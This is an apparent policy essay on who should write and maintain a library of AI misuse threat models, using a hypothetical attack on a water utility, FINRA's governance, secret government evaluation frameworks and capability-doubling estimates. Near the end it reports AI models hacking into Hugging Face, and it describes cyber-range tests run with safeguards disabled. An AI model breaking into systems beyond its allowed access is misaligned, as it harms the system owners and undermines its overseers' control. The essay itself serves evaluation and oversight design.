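| Board | Public and industry members, if it follows FINRA | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives, in unstated numbers | Not disclosed | Independent members outnumber industry members by two or three |
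| Rule approval | A federal agency, if it follows FINRA | Federal oversight, with no stated power to approve or reject tests | The body reports to the SEC, whose exact role is unclear | A government agency approves every rule and can impose its own |
| Enforcement | Little detail on who checks compliance | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release in the US | Unclear | The body's staff audit developers, and the agency can also act directly |
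| Who would probably write entries | The private body | The body with the developers' advice, later on its own | AI and financial companies would both have a say | The body's staff, with people on loan from developers |

Hassabis and Thomas write about tests and rules, not threat models, but anyone who designs a test of misuse has to decide who the attacker is. Under Hassabis's plan, the body would at first develop its tests in consultation with the leading developers, then later build its own and keep them from the developers. The first utility entry would therefore probably reflect the developers' view of what beginners can do, and later drafters would start from that text.

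Hassabis would also have developers share each model up to 30 days before release. That window is too short for the utility entry, because its trial takes about a month after the custodian has found volunteers, and someone then has to analyze the results.

The plan linked to Bessent would let Wall Street as well as Silicon Valley play a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks worry about AI-assisted hacking, so including them would give potential victims some influence and could help balance that of the developers. But banks would care most about attacks on banks, so other potential victims, such as water companies, would still need their own representatives.

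In Thomas's July design, technical staff would draft the rules, and the board could only approve or reject them. This keeps the developers' board members from writing the rules, although staff on loan could bring their employers' assumptions. Developers would also name safety officers, who would form a joint committee and could report problems directly to the board, such as an agent coaching a beginner through a break-in.

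Thomas's best protection against omission is to let the supervising agency order the body to propose a rule on a specific subject by a deadline, and impose its own rule if the response is inadequate. So if the library had nothing on water utilities, the agency could demand an entry. But the agency would have to notice the gap and want to fill it, and Thomas accepts that any supervisor will follow the politics of the party in power.

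Thomas proposed stronger safeguards in July than in April. The April version gave each developer a board seat, took fees directly from the developers and made the Frontier Model Forum the SRO. The July version let the developers elect a limited number of board members, gave independent members a majority and replaced the fees with the levy. These changes are improvements, because under the April version the Forum would have written a library that had legal force.

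### Where the plans stand

None of the four has taken effect. In July the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan linked to Bessent, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The administration then internally circulated a draft executive order for an AI SRO, but the order stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The administration appears to have issued no such order by early December.

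Thomas argues that a complete version needs a law to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Before such a law passes, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, and the government could then make compliance a condition of its contracts. Developers would have a reason to join but could still quit.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set up their own standards authority without government oversight. It could still write good entries, but no government agency could order it to write one that its founders disliked.

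### How well has FINRA's public majority worked?

A common defense against capture is to give outsiders most of the board seats. FINRA's board has 12 seats for public members, 10 for industry members and one for its chief executive. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) also lists 10 seats for industry and most of the others for the public.

That majority is thin, because the ten industry members need only two of the twelve public members to win a vote if they vote together. The chair can also come from industry. In May 2026 the chair was Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial (FINRA, 2026).

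The public majority grew out of a scandal. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had not adequately overseen the Nasdaq stock market, and that the dealers who traded there had too much influence over the regulator. The SEC imposed 14 requirements, including substantial representation for people outside the industry.

FINRA now wants to give industry the majority of seats, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), an article in the minor outlet Bureaucracy Times that cites FINRA's filing and fact sheet. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page confirms that FINRA proposed amending its by-laws but doesn't mention the balance of seats. The SEC announced the proposal on November 10, comments were due on December 4, and the SEC has not yet announced a decision.

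As Bureaucracy Times describes the proposal, the board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more from industry than from the public. A 13-member board would have seven industry members, five public members and the chief executive, so industry could win any vote with only its own members' votes. Industry could also hold a majority on the nominations and regulatory policy committees, but not on the audit committee.

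FINRA argues that the change would bring in more expertise and a wider range of firms. It also says that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff and the SEC still protect its independence. The point about Nasdaq is fair, but it wouldn't help an AI custodian much, because the custodian's conflict would come from depending on the companies it assesses, not from owning an exchange.

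FINRA's proposal suggests that a safeguard can weaken once people forget the scandal behind it. Public members hold most seats on FINRA's current board, so at least some of them presumably supported the proposal. A law creating an AI SRO should therefore require an independent majority on the board, so that the board can't ask its supervisor to change the requirement.

Outsiders can also lose their independence while keeping their seats. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest over time. For example, a retired professor on the custodian's board might later start advising an investor in AI companies, and the list of board members would not show the change.

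Thomas's rule for choosing independent members creates another weakness. A candidate would need a majority of the independent members and a majority of the industry members, because Thomas wants people whom both sides respect. But the industry members could reject a water engineer who had argued for the utility entry, and candidates who wanted the job would learn to avoid such arguments. Letting the industry members comment on candidates but not block them would be safer.

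Finally, a body can have a public majority and still be lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which isn't neutral because it advises firms that litigate over securities, thought at least 13 deserved it. FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has also said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. A library could fail in the same way if it had a demanding utility entry but nobody acted on a bad result.

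### When companies pay for their own ratings

Credit ratings are the standard example of what can go wrong when companies pay for their own assessments. A company or bank that wants to sell bonds usually chooses a rating agency and pays it to judge how likely the bonds are to default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their top rating to many securities built on risky home loans, and investors lost heavily when borrowers stopped paying. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls this payment arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators, and says it undermined public trust during the crisis.

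A bank that expected a poor rating from one rating agency could take its next deal to another, so a strict agency risked losing business. The agencies also published much of their method, which helped banks design securities that barely qualified for a top rating. AI developers could similarly train a model to pass a known test without making it safer in other situations.

A self-regulatory organization with compulsory membership would prevent the shopping, because a developer that disliked the utility entry would have no other library to choose. The precedent therefore counts more against having several competing custodians than against having one. The Cato Institute proposes a network of specialized evaluators, some of them competing, and acknowledges that companies might look for the easiest one.

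A single custodian would still be exposed to joint pressure from its funders. If every developer wanted a less demanding library, they could argue together for a smaller budget. FINRA's 3,000 firms differ greatly in size and business, but Thomas estimates that an AI SRO might have about a dozen members, who could agree on a position more easily.

Thomas's levy would deal with much of this. Companies that provide computing power would pay it and pass the cost on to their customers, and the law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. The minimum matters most because it would prevent developers from underfunding the custodian. Some assessed firms would still pay the levy, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop AI models, but they couldn't withhold the money after a harsh entry. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further and proposes funding safety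 specifications only with money from outside the industry.

### Does the money have to come from industry?

Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs who wrote the EU's Code of Practice, criticized Hassabis's plan for starting as voluntary. He told *Fortune* that the pragmatic case for this was understandable but that the plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

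Both changes would help, but they mainly concern compliance with existing rules. An auditor who checked developers against the library would find nothing wrong if the utility entry was missing. Auditors would also need the right to report missing scenarios.

Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, raises a broader objection in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026). Steele argues that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it, and worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

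The history of American financial regulation partly supports Steele. The Cato Institute recounts that in the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. Partly for constitutional reasons, Cato concludes that a single private body shouldn't have the power to set AI standards, investigate companies and punish them.

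Supporters of an SRO reply that only industry can pay for enough experts. Hassabis argues that most of the money will probably have to come from industry to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. Thomas says that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, and that Congress in practice doesn't let civil servants earn that much. At that price, hiring ten engineers would use up the $10 million allocation of the American government's AI testing center.

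This argument is strong for testing but weaker for writing threat models. Murray and colleagues needed only twenty authors for their nine models, and the specialists in pumps and criminal gangs needed for the utility entry don't cost $1 million a year. Britain's AISI has also shown that a government can build a capable testing team with public money.

A custodian could also take the industry's money without giving it board seats. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory fund an ordinary regulator through industry fees and let it hire at market rates, but doubts that Congress would do it. So the case for industry board members depends mostly on their knowledge, which a custodian could also get by inviting people from the industry to comment on drafts. Matching developers' salaries would also give staff less reason to please a future employer, whoever provides the money.

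Thomas also expects competition among the developers to keep the SRO honest, because some company will always gain from strict enforcement against its rivals. That could work for a rule that one developer already meets, but it would work less well for the utility entry if every developer had to pay for the same trial and none expected to do well.

### Checks an outsider could run

Journalists, legislators and small charities can't repeat the custodian's tests, but they can look for signs of capture if the custodian publishes the right records. Most of these records would not help an attacker.

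The custodian should publish how each board member voted and let members on the losing side publish their reasons. Outsiders could then count how often the industry members voted together and how often they won. Publishing the actor field before and after the board's changes would also help. If the budget assumed for criminals fell from $50,000 to $5,000 between the draft and the final version, someone should have to defend the cut. Outsiders should also be suspicious of a board that never disagrees in public, since its members may be arguing before the meeting.

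A log of rejected entries would make omissions visible. Here is an invented record for the utility entry, assuming a board of nine independent members and six from industry:

| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Five people with little hacking skill use an AI agent to disrupt a regional water utility |
| Proposed by | A water company, September 2026 |
| Decision | Rejected, November 2026 |
| Independent members' votes | 5 for, 4 against |
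| Industry members' votes | 0 for, 6 against |
| Reason | Not enough evidence that beginners can direct a capable agent |
| Evidence requested | Usage records from four developers, of which one replied |
| What would reopen the case | A trial in which beginners reach the control network, or a confirmed attack |
| Next review | February 2027 |

Three developers didn't supply the evidence that might have changed the decision, and the industry members overrode a majority of the independent members. Both facts are in the record alongside the reason, which sounds sensible by itself, so a legislator could question the custodian's director about them.

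An outsider examining a custodian's funding should ask what share comes from assessed firms, what share comes from the largest of them, and whether they can stop paying. Suppose a custodian spends $20 million a year and gets $8 million from one developer. If the $8 million is a voluntary donation, the developer could force the custodian to cut 40% of its work by withdrawing it. A compulsory levy of the same size would be much less worrying. The custodian should also report free services, such as computing time and staff on loan, at their market price.

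Fines need separate accounting, because a body that keeps them has a financial interest in its own decisions. FINRA's board approves how to use each year's fine money, and FINRA (2026) listed the latest approval in a public report on the board's March meeting.

Cooling-off periods should apply in both directions. Someone who joins the custodian from a developer would stay out of decisions about that company for a fixed time, and someone who leaves the custodian would wait before joining a developer. Outsiders could check many of these moves against public job histories. Six months of paid leave would cost about $500,000 at Thomas's price for an engineer, so a small custodian might limit the rule to people who approve entries or lead their drafting. Staff on loan return to their employer by design, so it would be simpler to let them advise on entries without drafting them.

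None of these records would show a scenario that people were too discouraged to propose. An outsider can test whether the process discourages proposals by submitting one. A water company, for example, could submit the utility scenario and record the date, whether the custodian logs it, who reviews it, and how long a reasoned answer takes. If several proposals that would be expensive for developers wait much longer than cheap ones, the custodian should have to explain why.

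## Handling classified and hazardous information

Records of votes and rejected entries help outsiders only if the custodian can publish them. Some information that belongs in a good entry would help criminals, and some comes from a government or company that doesn't want it published. The custodian needs clear rules for withholding such material, because otherwise anyone who dislikes scrutiny can call an inconvenient fact sensitive.

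### Three reasons to withhold part of an entry

A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would damage national security. Only people who have passed a background check and received a security clearance may read it. An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information, such as details that would help an attacker, whether or not they are classified. Commercial confidentiality protects a company's business, and disclosing the information may harm no one else.

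| Reason | Example from the utility entry | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | An intelligence report that a criminal group has tried steps 3 and 4 | The agency that classified it, or a senior enough official such as the president |
| Information hazard | The design of the mock utility network | Whoever holds the information, usually the custodian |
| Commercial confidentiality | A developer's count of beginners who asked its agent for help with an attack | The developer, or a court or law that overrides it |

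Nobody is in overall charge of information hazards, so a cautious holder can wait indefinitely. Nemesys Insights' test prompts, for example, were still awaiting their safety review in December 2025. A custodian could avoid such delays by naming the people who decide and giving them a deadline.

One fact can also fall under all three headings. Suppose a developer's records show that a beginner used the developer's agent to get from the office network to the pumps. The developer may treat the case as a commercial secret, the method is hazardous, and an intelligence agency that receives the report may classify its own analysis. The developer could then agree to publication and still be unable to publish.

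Secrecy makes errors and interference harder to find. If the custodian hides the actor field, outsiders can't see whether somebody has lowered the criminals' assumed budget, or tell whether the hidden text is dangerous, embarrassing or just poorly researched. The harm depends on which field is hidden. Few outsiders could judge the layout of a mock network, so hiding it does little harm, but hiding the assumption about beginners would prevent outsiders from checking the part of the entry most likely to be wrong.

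### What Executive Order 14409 keeps secret

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to set up two things.

The agencies had to develop a classified set of benchmark tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

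The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose the partners that get this early access. That release could come well before the public one, although several news reports describe the 30 days as the period before public release. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory license.

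The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. So outsiders don't know whether the NSA's director has state hackers or beginners in mind, or whether the agencies have described an attacker in writing at all.

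The classified process probably can't test the utility entry's main assumption either, because an uplift trial needs beginners and few beginners have security clearances. The order's benchmark also covers only hacking, so it wouldn't help with entries on biological weapons.

### The August decision not to publish

The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, so policymakers expected to see the framework. The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. An official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

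The next day, officials went through the framework with companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present, and *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) adds Google. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

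Some of the contents became public anyway. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, the models would be kept in high-security storage, few employees could use them, and detailed logs would record who did.

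The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law on access to government records, and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers got them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

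On October 30 the government refused to release the framework itself, despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The small outlet Bot Mutiny summarizes the government's letter and index in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). They cover 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

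| Record | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|
| The seven-page framework, dated July 31 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal advice |
| A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24 | The privacy of internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 46 pages in all | National security, the 2015 law, and commercial confidentiality |

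The national security claim for the framework is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the text later. But the government now says it can't safely release any part of a document it has discussed with a group of companies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6.

The messages about trusted partners show that there can be more than one reason to keep information secret. The government says it drew up the lists of partners from companies' confidential customer lists. Even if a company waived confidentiality, the government could still refuse disclosure on national security grounds.

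A fourth reason for secrecy is to keep internal advice private, and a library should use it sparingly. Reviewers may need privacy to discuss an early draft frankly, but once the custodian approves or rejects an entry, the public needs to know why.

### Does the framework need to be secret?

A column in Semafor gives the best argument for some secrecy. Early access lets the American government learn before others what new models can do, including for its own hacking and defense, and any government would want to keep that knowledge private. If the NSA learned that a new agent could reliably cross into the networks that run water pumps, announcing it before utilities had improved their defenses would be reckless.

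But that is an argument for hiding test results and methods, not for hiding which models the government reviews or what happens during a review. The same column notes that nobody approves medicines by secret methods and that hiding the whole process does little for public confidence.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that details useful to attackers should stay classified and proposes narrow restrictions to protect them. It sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Without these, outside researchers can't tell whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions are sound. Cato adds that people will suspect favoritism whether a model passes or fails.

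Secrecy can also stop developers from training their models to pass a known test, which would justify hiding test questions from the companies. The White House has done nearly the opposite with the framework, since the companies under review know what is in it and the public doesn't.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the review is voluntary in name only. The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's models on June 12, ten days after the order ruled out compulsory licensing. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The article also describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuses the other.

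That example is hypothetical, and the think tank, which is on the left, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a developer that has just watched a rival lose its product will probably find it hard to refuse a request. A developer also needs more information to contest a secret test's result when the consequences are greater. If a bad score on the utility entry could stop a launch, the developer should at least be told which attacker the test assumes, what the pass mark is and how its own system scored.

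Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also objected, calling the decision "baffling", and a coalition from the left and right asked for the framework to be published (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan wants AI oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", and also covers smaller labs' complaints. By mid-October the framework was still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, the subject of September's dispute over AISI's access.

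### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

The order mostly moves information from companies to the government. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that companies also need to learn what the government knows about attackers. She used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and the government would share classified and company-sensitive information.

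Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and answers, dangerous abilities they found in their models, and evidence of foreign targeting. They wouldn't hand over proprietary information or records that identify users. In return, the center would give them intelligence about how hostile groups try to obtain and use dangerous technology. It would also run classified tests and assess whether releasing particular data would be hazardous.

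Hersman would start with biological threats, because biological attacks are rare and much of what governments know about the people who might attempt one is highly classified. A drafter without access to that material has to guess what to write in the actor field. Cyberattacks, by contrast, are common, and organizations already share unclassified information about them.

Few people at AI companies could read the intelligence in full, so the center would rely on "tear lines". A tear line divides the secret part of a report from a less classified summary that others may read. Here is how that might work for the utility entry, with an invented report:

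- Above the line: the group's name, the agent it used, the utility it attacked, and the informant who described the attempt.
- Below the line: "A criminal group without specialist training has used a commercial AI agent to try to enter a water utility's control network. Medium confidence."

The summary would justify a new version of the entry if the agency agreed to release it that widely. Readers would still have to trust the agency, but they would know which assumption had changed and how confident the agency was.

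Hersman also wants legal protection for firms that share information in good faith, and barriers to keep the government from using that information for punitive regulation or law enforcement. The center would stay out of foreign intelligence collection and domestic policing. Companies and the government would govern it together.

The barriers are necessary because trust is low. Hersman describes the government's treatment of Anthropic in June as seemingly punitive and arbitrary, and other companies will consider it when deciding whether to report anything.

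A fine would clearly be punitive, but forcing a dangerous agent off the market might both punish its developer and protect the public. If the barrier prevented that, officials could know about a serious danger and be unable to act on it, but if the barrier allowed it, companies would have a reason to withhold information. A law could settle this in advance by letting the government use shared information to stop an imminent attack but not to impose penalties. Using the information to revise a library entry should be easier to agree on, because the new entry would apply to every developer and needn't name the one that reported the problem.

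Legal protection can also keep information from outsiders. Hersman cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a model for protecting companies, but the government cited the same law in October when it refused to release the framework. A new law for AI should protect what companies submit without hiding the rules the government writes for them.

### Foreign staff, slow clearances and export controls

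Hersman notes that clearing company employees takes a long time, and that the cleared group would stay small and limited to US citizens. AI companies employ many people who are not US citizens. If a developer's best specialist in industrial control systems were Canadian, they might never see the intelligence behind steps 3 and 4.

Hersman would therefore have a core of cleared experts and give other people one-time access to particular secrets. The center would divide its most sensitive material into compartments, so that clearance for one subject didn't give access to the rest. It would also lower the classification of documents on a schedule. This would suit a library well, because intelligence about an attack in 2026 may reveal little about anyone's methods by 2028, and without a set date people have little reason to review the classification.

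Export-control law can restrict even unclassified technical information. Under American law, sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague in the next office can count as an export. Hersman notes that a lab that shares controlled findings about weapons risks civil penalties and criminal charges, so its safest course is to tell nobody. A formal center could establish who may receive which information, but easing some restrictions may require changing the law.

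Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle here than for the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, because the center could combine anonymized information from several companies without rivals having to give it to one another.

Hersman thinks a fully international center would take too long to negotiate and prefers a network that the allied governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could join later. Most countries know much less about these threats than America and Britain do, so an international library could contain entries that most members had no way to check.

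The center would be a source for the library but a poor custodian of it. The firms being assessed would help govern the center, and the public would not see most of its work, so outsiders would struggle to detect the kinds of capture a custodian must guard against.

### Who would see what in the utility entry

The Council on Foreign Relations article on an AI regulator proposes three levels of disclosure for test results: unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the lab concerned, and classified details of what a model can do. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, wrote it with Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy. They want the levels set from the first day because "national-security designations expand when left undefined". This seems to have happened to the framework, which was "unclassified" in August and a national security secret in October.

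A library could adapt the three levels into tiered access, which means keeping versions of the same entry at different levels of detail for different readers. For the utility entry, it could look like this:

| Part | Public | Assessed firms | Cleared evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Five people with little hacking skill, under $50,000 and a month to spend | The same, plus rules for recruiting volunteers | The same, plus intelligence on real groups like this one |
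| Steps | All five, with how much AI helps at each | The same, plus the abilities to test at steps 3 and 4 | The same, plus methods that real attackers have used |
| Harm | The full estimate | The same | The same, plus the types of utility most at risk |
| Test | What it measures and the pass mark | A practice network | The practice network and the network for the final test |
| Evidence | Published tests and attacks, plus a list of what is missing and why | The same, plus unpublished findings about their own models | Findings about all models, plus intelligence reports |
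| Assumptions | All of them | The same | The same, plus any classified reasons to doubt them |
| Results | A rating for each model | Full results for their own models | Full results for all models |

The assessed firms see more than the public does, but they don't see the final network, because they could train an agent to get through it. They also don't see one another's results, because those results would reveal a competitor's unreleased product.

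Classified and hazardous material need separate handling even within the last column. A tester at a nonprofit may be trustworthy enough to see the final network but have no clearance. If the custodian built that network from public knowledge and kept the intelligence in the evidence field, uncleared and foreign evaluators could still run the test. Cleared evaluators would be needed only to confirm that the network was realistic.

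Biology entries would have to show the public less than the utility entry does. Publishing that AI helps most at steps 3 and 4 of the utility attack probably gives a criminal little, since getting from the office network to the pumps is an obvious aim. Naming the hardest step in making a biological weapon, and adding that AI helps with it, could show a beginner where to focus. The public version might include the actor, the harm, the assumptions and a rough outline, with the detailed steps reserved for vetted specialists.

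For each gap, the public version should give the reason, who can lift the restriction, and the date of the next review. A label might read, "One item of evidence for step 3 is classified. The originating agency can release it. The next review is in May 2027." Occasionally an item's existence will itself be secret. The custodian could then omit the label and count the item in a yearly total of hidden items for the whole library, so that readers could still notice if the number doubled.

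### Letting intelligence inform a test without writing it

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that a small cleared group within the intelligence agencies should help refine the design of tests, but that the government shouldn't write them. Under Executive Order 14409, however, government agencies build the benchmark and the NSA's director decides what counts as a covered model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* would give the leading role in evaluation to the civilian center now called CAISSI. That would bring in evaluation specialists, but the government would still write the tests.

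In a library, the custodian's staff would draft the utility entry from public evidence and send it to the cleared group. The group could reply that $50,000 was too low, or that it knew of nothing that contradicted the assumption about beginners, but it would not send replacement text. The custodian would decide whether to change the entry and record that classified advice had informed the decision.

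An agency could still steer the library by choosing what to mention. It might report every foreign group that used AI to attack a utility but leave out a weakness that its own hackers wanted to exploit. The custodian can't fully prevent this, just as it can't prevent a developer from sharing only favorable records. But it can count how often the cleared group's advice made an entry more demanding and how often it made one less demanding. If nearly all the advice on one subject had the same effect, legislators with access to secret material should ask to see the reasons.

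The timing of changes could also reveal secrets. If the custodian revised the utility entry three days after a failed attack, the attackers might guess that someone had been watching them. Publishing changes on fixed dates, as MITRE does with ATT&CK, would make it harder to connect a revision to an attack. Urgent warnings could go straight to the utilities and developers that need them.

### Why spies would want the full collection

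Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect any body with early access to every leading developer's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about Executive Order 14409, which could concentrate sensitive details of models and data on cyber threats in federal systems.

The complete library would be more useful to someone who stole it than its entries would be separately. A criminal with all the restricted entries could compare dozens of attacks, pick the one with the best odds for their budget, and look up which AI model helped most at the hardest step. A foreign intelligence service could work out from the evidence fields whom American agencies were watching, and perhaps how. A rival developer could read test results for unreleased products.

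The best protection is to avoid assembling the complete collection. A developer could keep its usage records and let the custodian's staff inspect them on site, and intelligence reports could stay with the agencies that wrote them. The custodian would store only its conclusions and a note of where the evidence is held. It could also keep the restricted versions in separate compartments and log every access, as the White House framework reportedly does for models under review.

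Restricting who can see each entry makes it harder to keep the library consistent. Someone who can see only the water entries won't notice that the entry on power plants makes the opposite assumption about beginners. Two or three editors could have access to everything, but spies would then focus on them.

The custodian also has to protect the library from the agents it tests. Forlini reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. In the utility test, an agent is told to break out of one network and into another, so the machines that run the test should have no connection to those that hold the restricted entries.

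## Revising the library as capabilities change

The utility entry is dated November 2026, and evidence that could change it appeared on December 1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that an AI agent tries to break into. Both OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, but it had not planted a way into the network. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, and the speed of progress surprised AISI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

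A custodian would now have to decide whether this result changes the ratings for steps 3 and 4, and how soon to publish the change.

### How far behind can an entry fall?

Suppose a custodian revises an entry every T months, using evidence that is already L months old. The entry is L months out of date right after a revision and T + L months out of date just before the next one, for an average of T/2 + L months.

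The harm this does depends on how fast AI improves. Researchers often measure that with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. If the time horizon doubles every d months, then:

doublings missed, at worst = (T + L) / d

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months (d = 4), a library revised quarterly from month-old evidence will be one doubling out of date just before each revision. A library revised twice a year from two-month-old evidence will be two doublings out of date, so models will be able to complete tasks four times as long as its entries assume. With year-old evidence and a three-year cycle, about what ISO and IEC allow for drafting a standard, the gap grows to twelve doublings.

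Published estimates of the doubling time, d, vary. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts it at eight months for hacking tasks as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. METR (2026) tested a broader set of software tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, for progress since 2024.

| Revision | Age of evidence | Doublings missed if d = 4 | With AISI's 4.7 months | With METR's 2.9 months |
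|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 1 month | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Every 6 months | 2 months | 2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Every 3 years | 12 months | 12 | 10.2 | 16.4 |

AISI's estimate may be too slow, because two later models substantially beat the trend. Evidence like this also ages before outsiders can use it. AISI made the estimate internally in February but published it only after reporting on one of those models in April, so it was at least two months old when a custodian could first have read it.

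The formula also gives the longest acceptable gap between revisions. A custodian willing to miss one doubling should revise at least every d − L months. If the evidence is a month old, that means every 3.7 months using AISI's figure and every 1.9 months using METR's.

The trial with beginners can't keep up with that, because it could easily take three months from recruitment to results, which is longer than METR's doubling time. The custodian could rerun the quicker mock-network test instead, and use an occasional full trial to check how well that test predicts what beginners achieve.

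### Limits of the measure

Some doublings in time horizon are harder for AI than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Two missed doublings could therefore matter a great deal for one entry and hardly at all for another.

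The estimates are also least reliable for the best models. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had in mid-2026.

The formula needs only the doubling time, which seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even a well-measured doubling time may not last. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026), though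 the cause is uncertain.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. At 80% reliability, extrapolations from METR's measure gave time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data showed, and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If attacks on utilities are as messy as real work, an entry may become outdated more slowly than the table suggests. But criminals don't need 80% reliability, since they can keep trying until one attack works.

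Finally, a doubling time smooths out sudden jumps in capability. In AISI's Zero Energy results, one OpenAI model never succeeded and a later one always did. An entry stating that AI agents can't break into a better-defended network could have become wrong with a single release.

### Slow fields and fast fields

The actor, the steps and the harm in the utility entry should change slowly, since criminals will still want ransoms and towns will still need water. The ratings of how much AI helps at each step can change with every new model, or even with a new version of an existing one. After AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version that succeeded in three of ten attempts at a cyber range no model had solved before.

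These fields need different procedures:

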